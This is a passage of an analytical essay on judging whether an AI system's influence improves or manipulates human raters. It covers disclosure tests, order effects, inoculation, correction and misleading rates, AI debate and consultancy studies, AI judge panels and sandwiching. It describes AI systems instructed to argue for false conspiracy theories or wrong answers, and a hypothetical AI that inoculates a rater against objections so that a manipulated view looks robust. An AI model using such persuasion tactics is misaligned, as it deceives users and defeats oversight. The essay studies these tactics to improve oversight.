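Improved judgment also produces approval, since people who learn to weigh evidence better are usually glad they did. Suppose that 90 per cent of raters whose judgment improved approve of the process, and so do 80 per cent of those whom the AI system manipulated. If a developer initially considers improvement and manipulation equally likely, a rater's approval raises the probability of improvement only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent, while disapproval lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33 per cent. Disapproval is therefore more informative,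 but few raters disapprove. To make approval more informative, the developer has to ask at a different time, supply more information or ask someone else.

### Approval in advance

Before the discussion, the developer could list the methods the AI system might use, such as statistics, personal stories, appeals to guilt and questions about consistency. The rater would then say which she accepts. Views she forms during the discussion can't affect her answer, so this addresses the problem of manipulation that leads people to approve of it.

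The drawback is that she has to decide in the abstract. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants chose rules before they knew what the rules would mean for particular lotteries, and they later dropped the rule in 13 per cent of the conflicts. A rater who has never been near an intensive care ward might rule out personal stories as too emotional, and so miss an honest account that would have taught her more than the figures. She may also approve too much. "Personal stories" covers both a typical case and a very rare one, and she may not think to ask which the system will use. Seeing the list may also put her on her guard, so that the discussion no longer affects her as it otherwise would have.

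A developer could reduce these drawbacks by borrowing the three-stage design. The rater would choose rules for the discussion, such as "use only typical cases", and afterwards see where the AI system broke any of them. She could then change her answer, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Some of the rules should again be absurd, such as "use only very rare cases", and a separate group of raters should see none of these in case they make the other rules look better. But if the discussion has changed a rater's view of what counts as fair, her decision to drop a rule is open to the same doubt as any other approval given after the discussion.

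### Approval after full disclosure

After the discussion, the developer could also tell the rater everything relevant: which reply the AI system was trying to promote, what its instructions were, which of its claims were false and what it left out. The rater would then say whether she approves of the process and answer the original question again. This comes close to testing Christman's condition, because she can say whether she would have resisted had she known this. If disclosure cut approval from 80 to 30 per cent among manipulated raters, but only from 90 to 85 per cent among those whose judgment improved, approval after disclosure would raise the probability of improvement from 50 to 74 per cent.

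Disclosure requires someone who knows how the influence worked. The developer can reveal an instruction to promote comfort care, but not a habit of argument that the system picked up in training and nobody has noticed. A manipulated rater may also excuse the manipulation when she learns of it, especially if the discussion changed her standards as well as her answer.

The disclosure can also bias her in the other direction. A heading like "How the AI system tried to influence you" encourages disapproval, and even a fair discussion can look sinister when someone lists its techniques. The developer therefore needs a comparison group that has a balanced discussion and then reads an equally detailed account of it. If approval falls just as far in that group, the disclosure has probably made people suspicious without helping them recognise manipulation. Raters who have read one disclosure may also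 distrust later discussions, so the developer may have to recruit new people each time.

### Judgment by people who were not exposed

Outsiders can judge the process, for example by reading a transcript of the discussion and saying whether the AI system treated the rater fairly. This is useful when the rater's own standards may have shifted, because the outsiders' standards did not come from that discussion.

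However, a full transcript exposes the outsiders to the same arguments, which may persuade them too. A summary reduces this risk but gives its writer a lot of influence over their verdict. Outsiders may also know too little about the person. A rater who recently lost her mother might find a question about her mother's last weeks helpful, while a stranger reading the exchange might think it cruel.

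Outsiders also have opinions about the subject. Someone who strongly favours treatment may object to any discussion that ends in comfort care. To measure this bias, the developer can prepare a second transcript in which the AI system uses the same techniques to argue for treatment, then show each version to a random half of the judges. If those who favour treatment accept techniques in one version that they condemn in the other, they are judging the conclusion rather than the process. This test requires twice as many judges, and the two transcripts are hard to match, because a frightening story about intensive care may have no equally frightening counterpart about comfort care.

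## Whether the new view survives counter-arguments

A developer can test a rater's new view by arguing against it, rather than asking whether she approves of it. If she came to prefer comfort care by weighing the reasons on both sides, she has already considered the main objections, so a good case for treatment should seldom change her answer. If she heard only one side, the same case may well lead her to prefer reply A again. Some views do change back when challenged. For example, after an AI system argued people into believing conspiracy theories, a correction undid the effect. But a view can also survive because its holder is stubborn, or because someone has taught her to dismiss objections.

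### Reversing the order

In the simplest design, everyone hears both sides and only the order differs. Half of the 200 raters hear the case for treatment first, and the other half hear the case for comfort care first. Suppose 66 per cent choose comfort care when they hear its case last, and 44 per cent when they hear it first. Both groups have had the same information, so the 22-point gap comes from the order. The margin of error on that gap is about 13 points.

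The gap is a net figure, so it can hide opposite effects. If 32 per cent of raters side with whichever case comes last and 10 per cent with whichever comes first, the gap is still 22 points. A gap of zero is therefore only weak evidence that order has no effect, because the two groups could be the same size. To find these raters, a developer could ask each person several questions, randomise the order of the cases, and check whether some people keep siding with the first or last speaker.

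The two cases should also be fixed scripts, because a second speaker who can answer the first has an advantage, and a rater who is moved by a good answer is not making a mistake.

The timing of arguments can also affect which side people favor. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) gave people the two sides of a court case about damages. The second side did better when people heard it a week after the first and gave their verdict immediately. The first side did better when people heard both back to back and gave their verdict a week later. A developer who tests only one schedule may miss an order effect that another would reveal.

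*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Dennis Chong and James Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on competing political messages, one about the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, and the other about limits to urban growth. Opposing messages roughly cancelled out when people received them together, but when the messages came days or weeks apart, most people sided with the latest one because the effect of the first had faded.

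The exceptions were people who formed an opinion as they read. In the Patriot Act experiment, the researchers encouraged this by asking some participants how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, while others only rated how dynamic the statement was. The first group held on to their early opinions and gave the later message less weight.

The raters who engage most with a briefing may be the most likely to keep their new view when they hear a counter-argument a week later, but they might have defended the opposite view just as firmly if they had read the opposite briefing first. A developer needs a second group that starts with the opposite briefing before treating this resistance as a sign of good judgment.

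### Arguing with people about Savage's axiom

Economists have applied this test to the independence rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck also studied. Under Leonard Savage's version, the *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they choose. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais gave Savage a pair of problems designed to make people break the principle. In a common version, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

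| Problem | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 | Risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2 | Risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose the safe option in problem 1 and the risky one in problem 2. In each problem, though, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person picks. With those tickets set aside, the two problems are identical, and someone who maximises expected utility should choose the safe option in both if

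0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u(0),

and the risky option in both if the inequality goes the other way.

Savage himself broke the axiom and then convinced himself that he had made an error (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020). Allais thought there was nothing to correct. In problem 1, choosing the risky option means giving up a guaranteed fortune. In problem 2, the person will probably win nothing anyway, so a slightly larger risk matters little to her.

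In the 1960s, researchers began asking ordinary participants to reconsider such choices, but Bayle and colleagues point out that the experimenters often guided the discussion. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, used written arguments instead. Participants first answered a version of Allais's problems. Those who had broken Savage's axiom then read his argument for obeying it, those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. But the study had only 29 participants, and no real money depended on their choices.

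The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people recruited through the University of Osnabrück, who earned €13 on average. Participants made 30 choices between lotteries, including the two that tested the axiom. They then saw those two choices again, along with their own answers and the argument against those answers.

| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched as the argument recommended |
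|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the axiom | Allais's | 87 | 31 (36%) |
| Broke the axiom | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53%) |

Two more people who had obeyed the axiom broke it in the direction opposite to the one Allais defended. The number breaking it therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61, but the arguments shifted the violations toward the pattern Allais considered reasonable. At first, people broke the axiom in each direction about equally often. Afterwards, 50 broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the reverse.

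Chance can explain little of the movement toward Allais. Careless answers should produce both kinds of violation at similar rates, yet 31 people moved in his direction and 2 in the other. Savage's apparent success could owe more to chance. Someone who picks at random in both problems obeys the axiom half the time, so if all 60 people who first broke it had been choosing at random, about 30 would have obeyed it the second time without reading anything. A comparison group that just chose again would have shown how much of the 53 per cent was due to chance.

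Humphrey and Kruse argue that participants were not just following advice, because then the two arguments should have been equally effective. But the difference in effectiveness does not rule out some obedience in both groups. Better evidence comes from a related experiment by Kruse, in which some people saw only the argument against their own choice and others saw both arguments. People who saw both had no single piece of advice to follow, but this made no detectable difference to whether they switched.

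Herweg and colleagues report that a follow-up study by Humphrey and Kruse also found that people kept choices that broke the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck, who explained their rules in abstract terms, saw more corrections overall, but not reliably more for this axiom.

The people who did not change their choices are the most informative cases for judging whether surviving a counter-argument shows that a view has improved. Fifty-four people still obeyed the axiom after reading Allais's argument, and 17 still chose as Allais recommended after reading Savage's. Two incompatible views therefore each survived the best-known argument against them. Both may be reasonable, if people can reasonably differ in how much they value certainty. But some of the 71 may not have understood the argument they read, and we cannot tell which ones from their choices alone.

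### Training people to resist

People can also learn in advance to withstand arguments. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire gave people a weakened attack on their beliefs, together with a rebuttal, to prepare them better for a stronger attack later. He compared this method to vaccination and called it *inoculation*.

McGuire used beliefs that his American students had rarely heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In an experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, published in 1961, students rated their agreement with such beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.6 without any attack on the belief and 6.6 after an attack they weren't prepared for. Reading arguments for the belief beforehand hardly helped, leaving the average at 7.4, but reading objections and their rebuttals beforehand kept it at 10.3. In a companion study, reading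 rebuttals also protected beliefs against objections the preparation had not mentioned.

That last result casts doubt on resistance as a sign of understanding, because the students were resisting arguments they had not yet considered. McGuire also tested the belief that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. In 1974 a World Health Organization committee recommended ending indiscriminate mass X-ray screening. Students whom McGuire had successfully inoculated would have been slower to accept a conclusion that experts later reached.

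Recent trials mostly teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, so that the training does not depend on a particular conclusion. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed people short videos about tactics such as false dilemmas and scapegoating. When they ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers became about 5 percentage points better at identifying a tactic in a test question asked within a day of viewing.

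Even this kind of training can make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of two online games that teach players how misinformation works. They found that players became more inclined to call both true and false news false, but no better at telling them apart. For example, a player might believe 70 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones before a game, and 60 and 30 per cent afterwards. The player would believe fewer false headlines, but the gap between true and false would still be 30 points.

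An AI system could inoculate a rater against reply A while recommending B. It might tell her that she will hear from families who were grateful for a few more weeks, and that such families are in denial. When a developer later presents the case for treatment, she recognises the argument and dismisses it. Her preference for comfort care looks robust because the system prepared her to reject that argument.

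### Selective resistance

Asking a rater to state the objection before she answers it can separate understanding from closed-mindedness. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an *ideological Turing test*, in which people try to present an opponent's view so well that a judge cannot tell them from someone who holds it. A developer could ask raters who now prefer B to write the best case for treatment, mix their answers with those of people who prefer treatment, and have supporters of treatment guess which group wrote each answer. If the judges do no better than chance, the raters have probably understood the objection.

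Asking raters to state the other side's case would expose a rater who dismisses grateful families as deluded. But it also favours fluent writers and anyone who can repeat a summary from the AI system. A lawyer can state the other side's case perfectly without being open to it, so the developer also needs to know whether a good objection could change the rater's mind.

For that, the developer can give raters who prefer B either a strong objection or a weak one, at random. A strong objection might be that the father had repeatedly told his children he wanted every available treatment. A weak one might be that a neighbour's cousin recovered from a different illness. The difference in how often they lead raters to switch is

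G = P(switch | strong objection) − P(switch | weak objection).

| Raters | Switch after strong objection | Switch after weak objection | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Suggestible | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Unmoved | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

The informative result is *selective resistance*, which means yielding to strong objections much more often than to weak ones. Detecting it requires both kinds of objection. If a developer used only weak objections, selective raters would look almost as steady as unmoved ones. If the developer used only strong objections, suggestible raters would look the most open to reason. Responses to the weak objection also roughly indicate how many people switch by chance or to please the developer.

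Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) found this pattern among people with a reason to think carefully. They asked university students to consider a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who believed the exam might affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed it would start only in ten years responded more to whether the proposal came from an expert body or a school class.

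Raters who do not change their view at all are harder to interpret. Some are closed-minded, but others may have weighed the strong objection long ago, and an argument they have already taken into account should not change their view again. The objection therefore has to be new to the rater. The developer could first ask raters to list the objections they know, then choose one they left out. If raters resist an objection they had already listed, whether they can state it fairly and give a relevant answer is better evidence of open-mindedness than whether they change their view.

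Selective resistance concerns how a person holds a view now, not how she acquired it. A rater who switched to B because of flattery might later respond sensibly to every objection, but that would not make her original switch an improvement.

### Rating the arguments

The measure is circular if "strong" just means "persuasive". Experiments in the tradition of Petty and Cacioppo often select strong arguments by testing which ones produce favourable thoughts. That works for studying when people pay attention, but a frightening and misleading anecdote could qualify as strong. Raters who changed their minds because it frightened them would then be counted as selective.

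When a counter-argument is factual, the developer can directly set how strong its evidence is. For example, two texts of the same length and tone could make the same claim about recovery, one citing a well-run study of 4,000 patients and the other citing 12 cases from one hospital. A rater who responds to evidence should change their view more after reading the first.

Arguments about values need judges who are not raters and do not know how the raters responded. Specialists can first remove arguments with false premises. The judges then score how much each remaining argument would matter to the choice if a person accepted its premises. The judges should include supporters of both replies, because people are less critical of evidence that supports their views. When Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite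 findings, each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing.

The developer can then keep only pairs of arguments that both camps rank in the same order. Supporters of comfort care may dislike the objection about the father's stated wishes, but most would presumably admit that it is better than the one about the neighbour's cousin. Some arguments will drop out because the camps disagree about them, perhaps including the argument that doctors should preserve life for as long as they can. The developer would then have no agreed measure of how strongly that principle should move a rater whose choice depends on it.

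## Whether the procedure moves people toward true answers more than false ones

When a question has a known answer, a developer can check whether people move toward the right answer more readily than toward a wrong one, without anyone having to agree on how strong the arguments are. Suppose an AI system discusses the safe dose of a painkiller with the 200 raters, and a pharmacist has confirmed that reply B is right. The developer tells the system to argue for B with a random half of the raters and for A with the rest. If the system wins over the same share of the raters who initially disagreed with it in each group, the conversation is equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. If it wins over a much larger share when it argues for B, something in the conversation is helping raters tell true from false.

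This test evaluates the procedure, not any one rater's change of mind. Suppose B is correct and a rater moves from A to B after the system argues for B. She might have moved from B to A just as readily if the system had argued for A. If so, she is right only because the system happened to be instructed to argue for the correct answer. Examining her cannot show whether this is the case, because she had only one of the two conversations.

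### Correction and misleading rates

A *verifiable question* is one whose right answer the researcher can check independently of the participants. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of participants with an initially wrong answer who end with the right one. The *misleading rate*, m, is the share of participants with an initially right answer who end with the wrong one. In the original painkiller example, 40 of the 120 raters who started with the wrong reply switched, so c was 33 per cent. Of the 80 who started with the right reply, 10 switched, so m was 12.5 per cent.

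If a share *p* of people start with the right answer, the procedure corrects (1 − p)c of the whole group and misleads pm of it. Accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − p)c − pm.

Take a procedure with c = 0.40 and m = 0.15. If 100 of 200 raters start with the right answer, it corrects 40 people and misleads 15, and accuracy rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If 160 of them start with the right answer, it corrects only 16 people and misleads 24, and accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent. The procedure is no worse in the second case, but it has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The gains and losses cancel out when

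p = c/(c + m),

which is about 73 per cent here. A discussion that helps the general public could therefore make a group of pharmacists less accurate.

The best procedure also depends on how many people start with the right answer. A more cautious one, with c = 0.10 and m = 0.02, breaks even at 83 per cent. If 50 per cent start with the right answer, it would add only 4 points, compared with 12.5 for the other procedure. The cautious procedure gives the better result when more than about 70 per cent start with the right answer.

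Repeating a procedure moves accuracy towards the break-even point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for language models that review their own answers. Each round multiplies the distance between current accuracy and the break-even point by 1 − c − m, or 0.45 in the example. Accuracy would rise from 50 per cent to 62.5 and then 68, or fall from 80 to 76 and then 74, and end up near 73 either way. The formula closely matched the results when the researchers had eight models review their answers five times. It would probably fit people less well, because someone who has withstood an argument once is likely to withstand it again.

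Both rates depend on the questions and the participants as well as the procedure. On easy questions, the few people who start with the wrong answer may be unusually stubborn, which lowers c. Careless clicking raises both rates, so a developer still needs a control group that answers twice with nothing in between.

### One AI system arguing for either side

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 2,724 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with a random half of the participants and against it with the other half.

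The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the standard model produced similar results, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand had tested only whether a model could argue people out of conspiracy theories.

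In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small increase in belief. Good evidence may sometimes lead people to abandon a theory, while a misleading case usually only makes one seem more plausible.

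Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theories, and said the misleading AI told them more that was new to them. They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose by more. They considered the two about equally unbiased. A developer choosing between the two on user ratings would therefore have picked the misleading one. One possible reason for its higher ratings is that people had picked theories they found partly believable, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them while the other contradicted them.

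After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants about the deception and had another AI rebut the false claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 17.7 points, which left people slightly more sceptical than they had been at the start. The quick reversal is reassuring, but the participants who had heard the case against their theory had no second conversation arguing the opposite way. The experiment therefore can't show that false beliefs are easier to reverse than true ones, and a dishonest "correction" might have worked just as well.

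In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief now rose by just 4.8 points when the model argued for a theory, but still fell by 11.2 when it argued against one. Part of the difference arose because the model did not really argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. But a gap of about 3 points remained when the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would argue either way.

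This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the instructions that make a model most persuasive can also make it less accurate. But requiring accuracy did not remove the misleading effect. In the third experiment, an automated fact-check gave claims for the theories an average score of 90 out of 100, compared with 91 for claims against them. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

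Conspiracy theories are also a rough substitute for verifiable questions, since a few turn out to be true, and a confidence rating does not divide people into right and wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Participants answered ten two-option questions, including trivia, while chatting with a partner who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer to some and the wrong answer to others. The partner was either another person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers paid quiz takers for right answers and human persuaders for winning people over.

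| Partner | Followed the partner toward the right answer | Followed the partner toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Another person | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People followed true advice much more often than false advice, but part of that gap doesn't come from the conversation. Someone who already knows the right answer will agree with a truthful partner without being persuaded. Researchers need to record people's answers before the conversation to distinguish those who already knew the right answer from those who learned it during the conversation.

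Claude was more persuasive than human partners whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points in the first case and lowered it by 10.3 points in the second. With equal numbers of each case, people were right about 71 per cent of the time with Claude and 75 per cent with a human partner. On these figures, Claude would be the better partner only if it argued for the right answer at least three-quarters of the time.

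### Debate and consultancy

The quiz takers heard from only one side, whereas in *debate* two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal relies on the idea that exposing a lie is easier than lying convincingly, so an honest debater should usually beat an equally skilled dishonest one.

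Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as in the test with the painkiller. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues extended it in 2024 to debates between stronger language models. In both studies the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in the 2023 consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to point out such evidence.

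These early studies paid little attention to what judges already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, acted either as a consultant or as both debaters, and the judges could ask it questions. Each procedure had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

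Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups of judges. Consultancy lowered it from 63 to 56 per cent among people with mainstream views, but raised it from 59 to 64 per cent among sceptics. Accuracy after debate was 15 points higher than after consultancy in the mainstream group and 5 points higher among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

Consultants who argued for the right answer were more persuasive than those who argued for a wrong one. They won over 75 per cent of the judges who had started with the wrong answer, while the others won over 51 per cent of those who had started with the right one. Yet the effects on accuracy were similar in size, because more judges had started with the right answer and so could be misled. Truthful consultants raised accuracy by 22 points and untruthful ones lowered it by 23. Average accuracy can therefore change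 by similar amounts in each direction even when people are more easily persuaded of true answers than false ones.

When a single consultant argued for the true answer, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent after a debate. When the consultant argued for a false answer, they were right 37 per cent of the time. On these figures, consultancy would beat debate if consultants argued for the truth in more than about 70 per cent of cases. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how often the consultant argues for the truth.

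*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 human judges across five conditions. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three short rounds, and each person judged only one claim. Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

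The published results of both studies contain enough detail to work out the two rates.

| Study | Procedure | Correction rate | Misleading rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% | 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% | 48% |

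Debate's advantage over consultancy was that it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. It did not correct a larger share of the mistaken ones. This makes sense if an opponent helps mainly by answering bad arguments before they mislead the judge. The rates from the October study are imprecise, though. The 11 per cent figure comes from 4 of 38 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 per cent.

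Part of the contrast in that study also comes from the two groups' different starting accuracy. If the consultancy group had started at 41 per cent and changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen by about 6 points, because it would have had more mistakes to correct. Debate's 16-point gain would still have been much larger, but the reported comparison of a clear gain with a small loss exaggerates the difference. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

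Judges did not notice that consultancy had failed to help them. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. A developer who asked them how much they had learned might well have preferred consultancy.

Correcting a belief about one claim should also help people judge related claims. Carro and colleagues gave another 89 people a debate and then a question on a different point in the same topic. These participants answered correctly 58 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The result was close to the 57.6 per cent in the main debate condition, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over. However, the difference between the two results has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

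### AI judges and panels

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a developer might want AI systems to judge the debates instead. Carro and colleagues tried this and found mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance could explain that drop, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

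Not all of these results show that AI systems are worse than people at judging debates. Several models started at about 85 per cent, probably because they had met the facts in training. At the correction and misleading rates in the table, human judges who started at 85 per cent would have lost about 4 points, so Claude Sonnet 4's drop is not much worse than the human rates would predict. But the same rates would have raised accuracy slightly from Gemma's starting point, so starting accuracy can't explain its large drop. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges did as well as people or better. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, and 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of their human participants and the debaters knew these details.

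Carro and colleagues tested whether a panel of judges, whose members can catch each other's mistakes, is safer than a single judge. They used panels of three or seven AI judges. They instructed some judges to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it.

When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were less likely to switch to the majority's view if the minority was wrong than if it was right. The table shows how often minority judges switched during the discussion.

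| Panel | Minority judges who started from the true belief | Minority judges who started from the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of three copies, minority judges were about three times as likely as majority judges to change their answer, which suggests that the minority judges were conforming. But conformity alone would not favour false answers. False arguments may have been more persuasive, or judges with a false starting belief may have followed their instructions more stubbornly. Results were worse when the three copies had to reach a consensus, with accuracy falling from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion.

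The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, although the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. Each judge in these panels also had a different demographic profile, so either the mix of models or the profiles could have caused the reversal. Developers should at least be wary of treating several copies of one model as independent judges.

Discussion did not help people much either. In groups of two to four human judges, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read the debate and stayed at about 62 per cent after they talked it over. Voting looked more promising. The researchers put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, without further discussion, and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, though most of that gain came from reading the debate.

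### When truth has an advantage

Having an opponent is the best-supported protection against being misled, but it works only if the opponent notices a flaw in the argument and the judge understands the reply. How each side presents its case also matters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study with 369 participants, found that persuasive presentation moved judgments by 8.6 points toward whichever side used it, right or wrong. These effects may cancel out if both debaters are equally persuasive, but training debaters to win doesn't guarantee this.

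Arguments for true answers also do better when someone can check the claims. In the conspiracy experiments, they had no advantage on average until the researchers required arguments to be accurate, and selective use of true facts still had some effect after that. An opponent can supply the facts a speaker leaves out, which an accuracy rule for a single speaker does not do. If both speakers invented their evidence, the judge would have little basis for a decision.

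The judge must also have something to learn. Debate has worked most clearly when the debaters knew something the judge did not, as in the experiments with hidden texts. Carro and colleagues note that when Zachary Kenton and others removed that advantage in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer directly. A judge who already has the facts, like a group that starts above its break-even point, gains little from hearing them again and can still be misled by a bad argument.

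A procedure can meet all these conditions in a test for the wrong reason. If the true answers tend to be longer or more cautiously worded, judges may learn to pick such answers without following the arguments. Rahman and colleagues tried to screen out claims with these clues. People who simply obey a system that always argues for the truth would also get excellent results, so the developer has to assign the sides at random.

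For the painkiller question, a developer can arrange two competent advocates, let each check the other's sources, and recruit raters who don't already know the safe dose. The question about the dying father can also be debated, and some of the claims in that debate can be checked. But neither rate can be measured for a choice without a known right answer, and a procedure that rarely misleads people about painkillers may mislead them more often about such a choice.

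## Testing a procedure on checkable questions before using it on values

Before using a reflection procedure on the question about the dying father, a developer can try it on questions like the one about the painkiller. If it corrects far more answers than it spoils, the developer uses it on questions of value. The same strategy applies to a test of individual shifts, such as whether a new view lasts a month. The developer measures how often shifts toward the right answer pass the test and how often other shifts do, then relies on those rates for questions with no answer key.

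### Sandwiching

AI researchers call one version of this strategy *sandwiching*. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Suppose a language model knows more about medicine than most people do, but does not reliably give them its best advice. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who can't judge medical advice unaided, and doctors, who can. The non-experts try out a method for getting good advice from the model, and doctors then score the results. The training can't involve the doctors or any data from them. If the non-experts do nearly as well as doctors would, the method may also work on problems where nobody is an expert.

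In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model, though this may be because they asked more about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants could have gained much of their advantage by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy raises scores without showing that people can judge an argument, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

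Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

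Researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts steer a model that writes software requirements, and success is measured by how close their results come to those of expert supervision. Because a good requirements document reflects what the user intended, this task brings sandwiching closer to questions of preference. But the software user already has an intention that they can't fully spell out, while a rater who has never thought about intensive care may not have formed one yet.

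### The transfer assumption

The strategy assumes that a test errs equally often on both kinds of question. Let π be the share of shifts that are improvements, *s* the share of improvements that pass the test, and *f* the share of other shifts that pass. The probability that a shift which passes is an improvement is then

P(improvement | pass) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

Suppose that on checkable questions the test passes 80 per cent of improvements and 20 per cent of other shifts. If a developer initially considers the two equally likely, a pass raises the probability that a shift is an improvement to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. If on value questions the test still passes 80 per cent of improvements but passes 60 per cent of other shifts, that probability is only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent.

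Such a rise in *f* is easy to imagine. If flattery leads a rater to choose the wrong dose of a painkiller, she may soon see the right dose on the packet, so her new answer is less likely to last a month than if flattery had led her to choose comfort care, which she can't check against a label.

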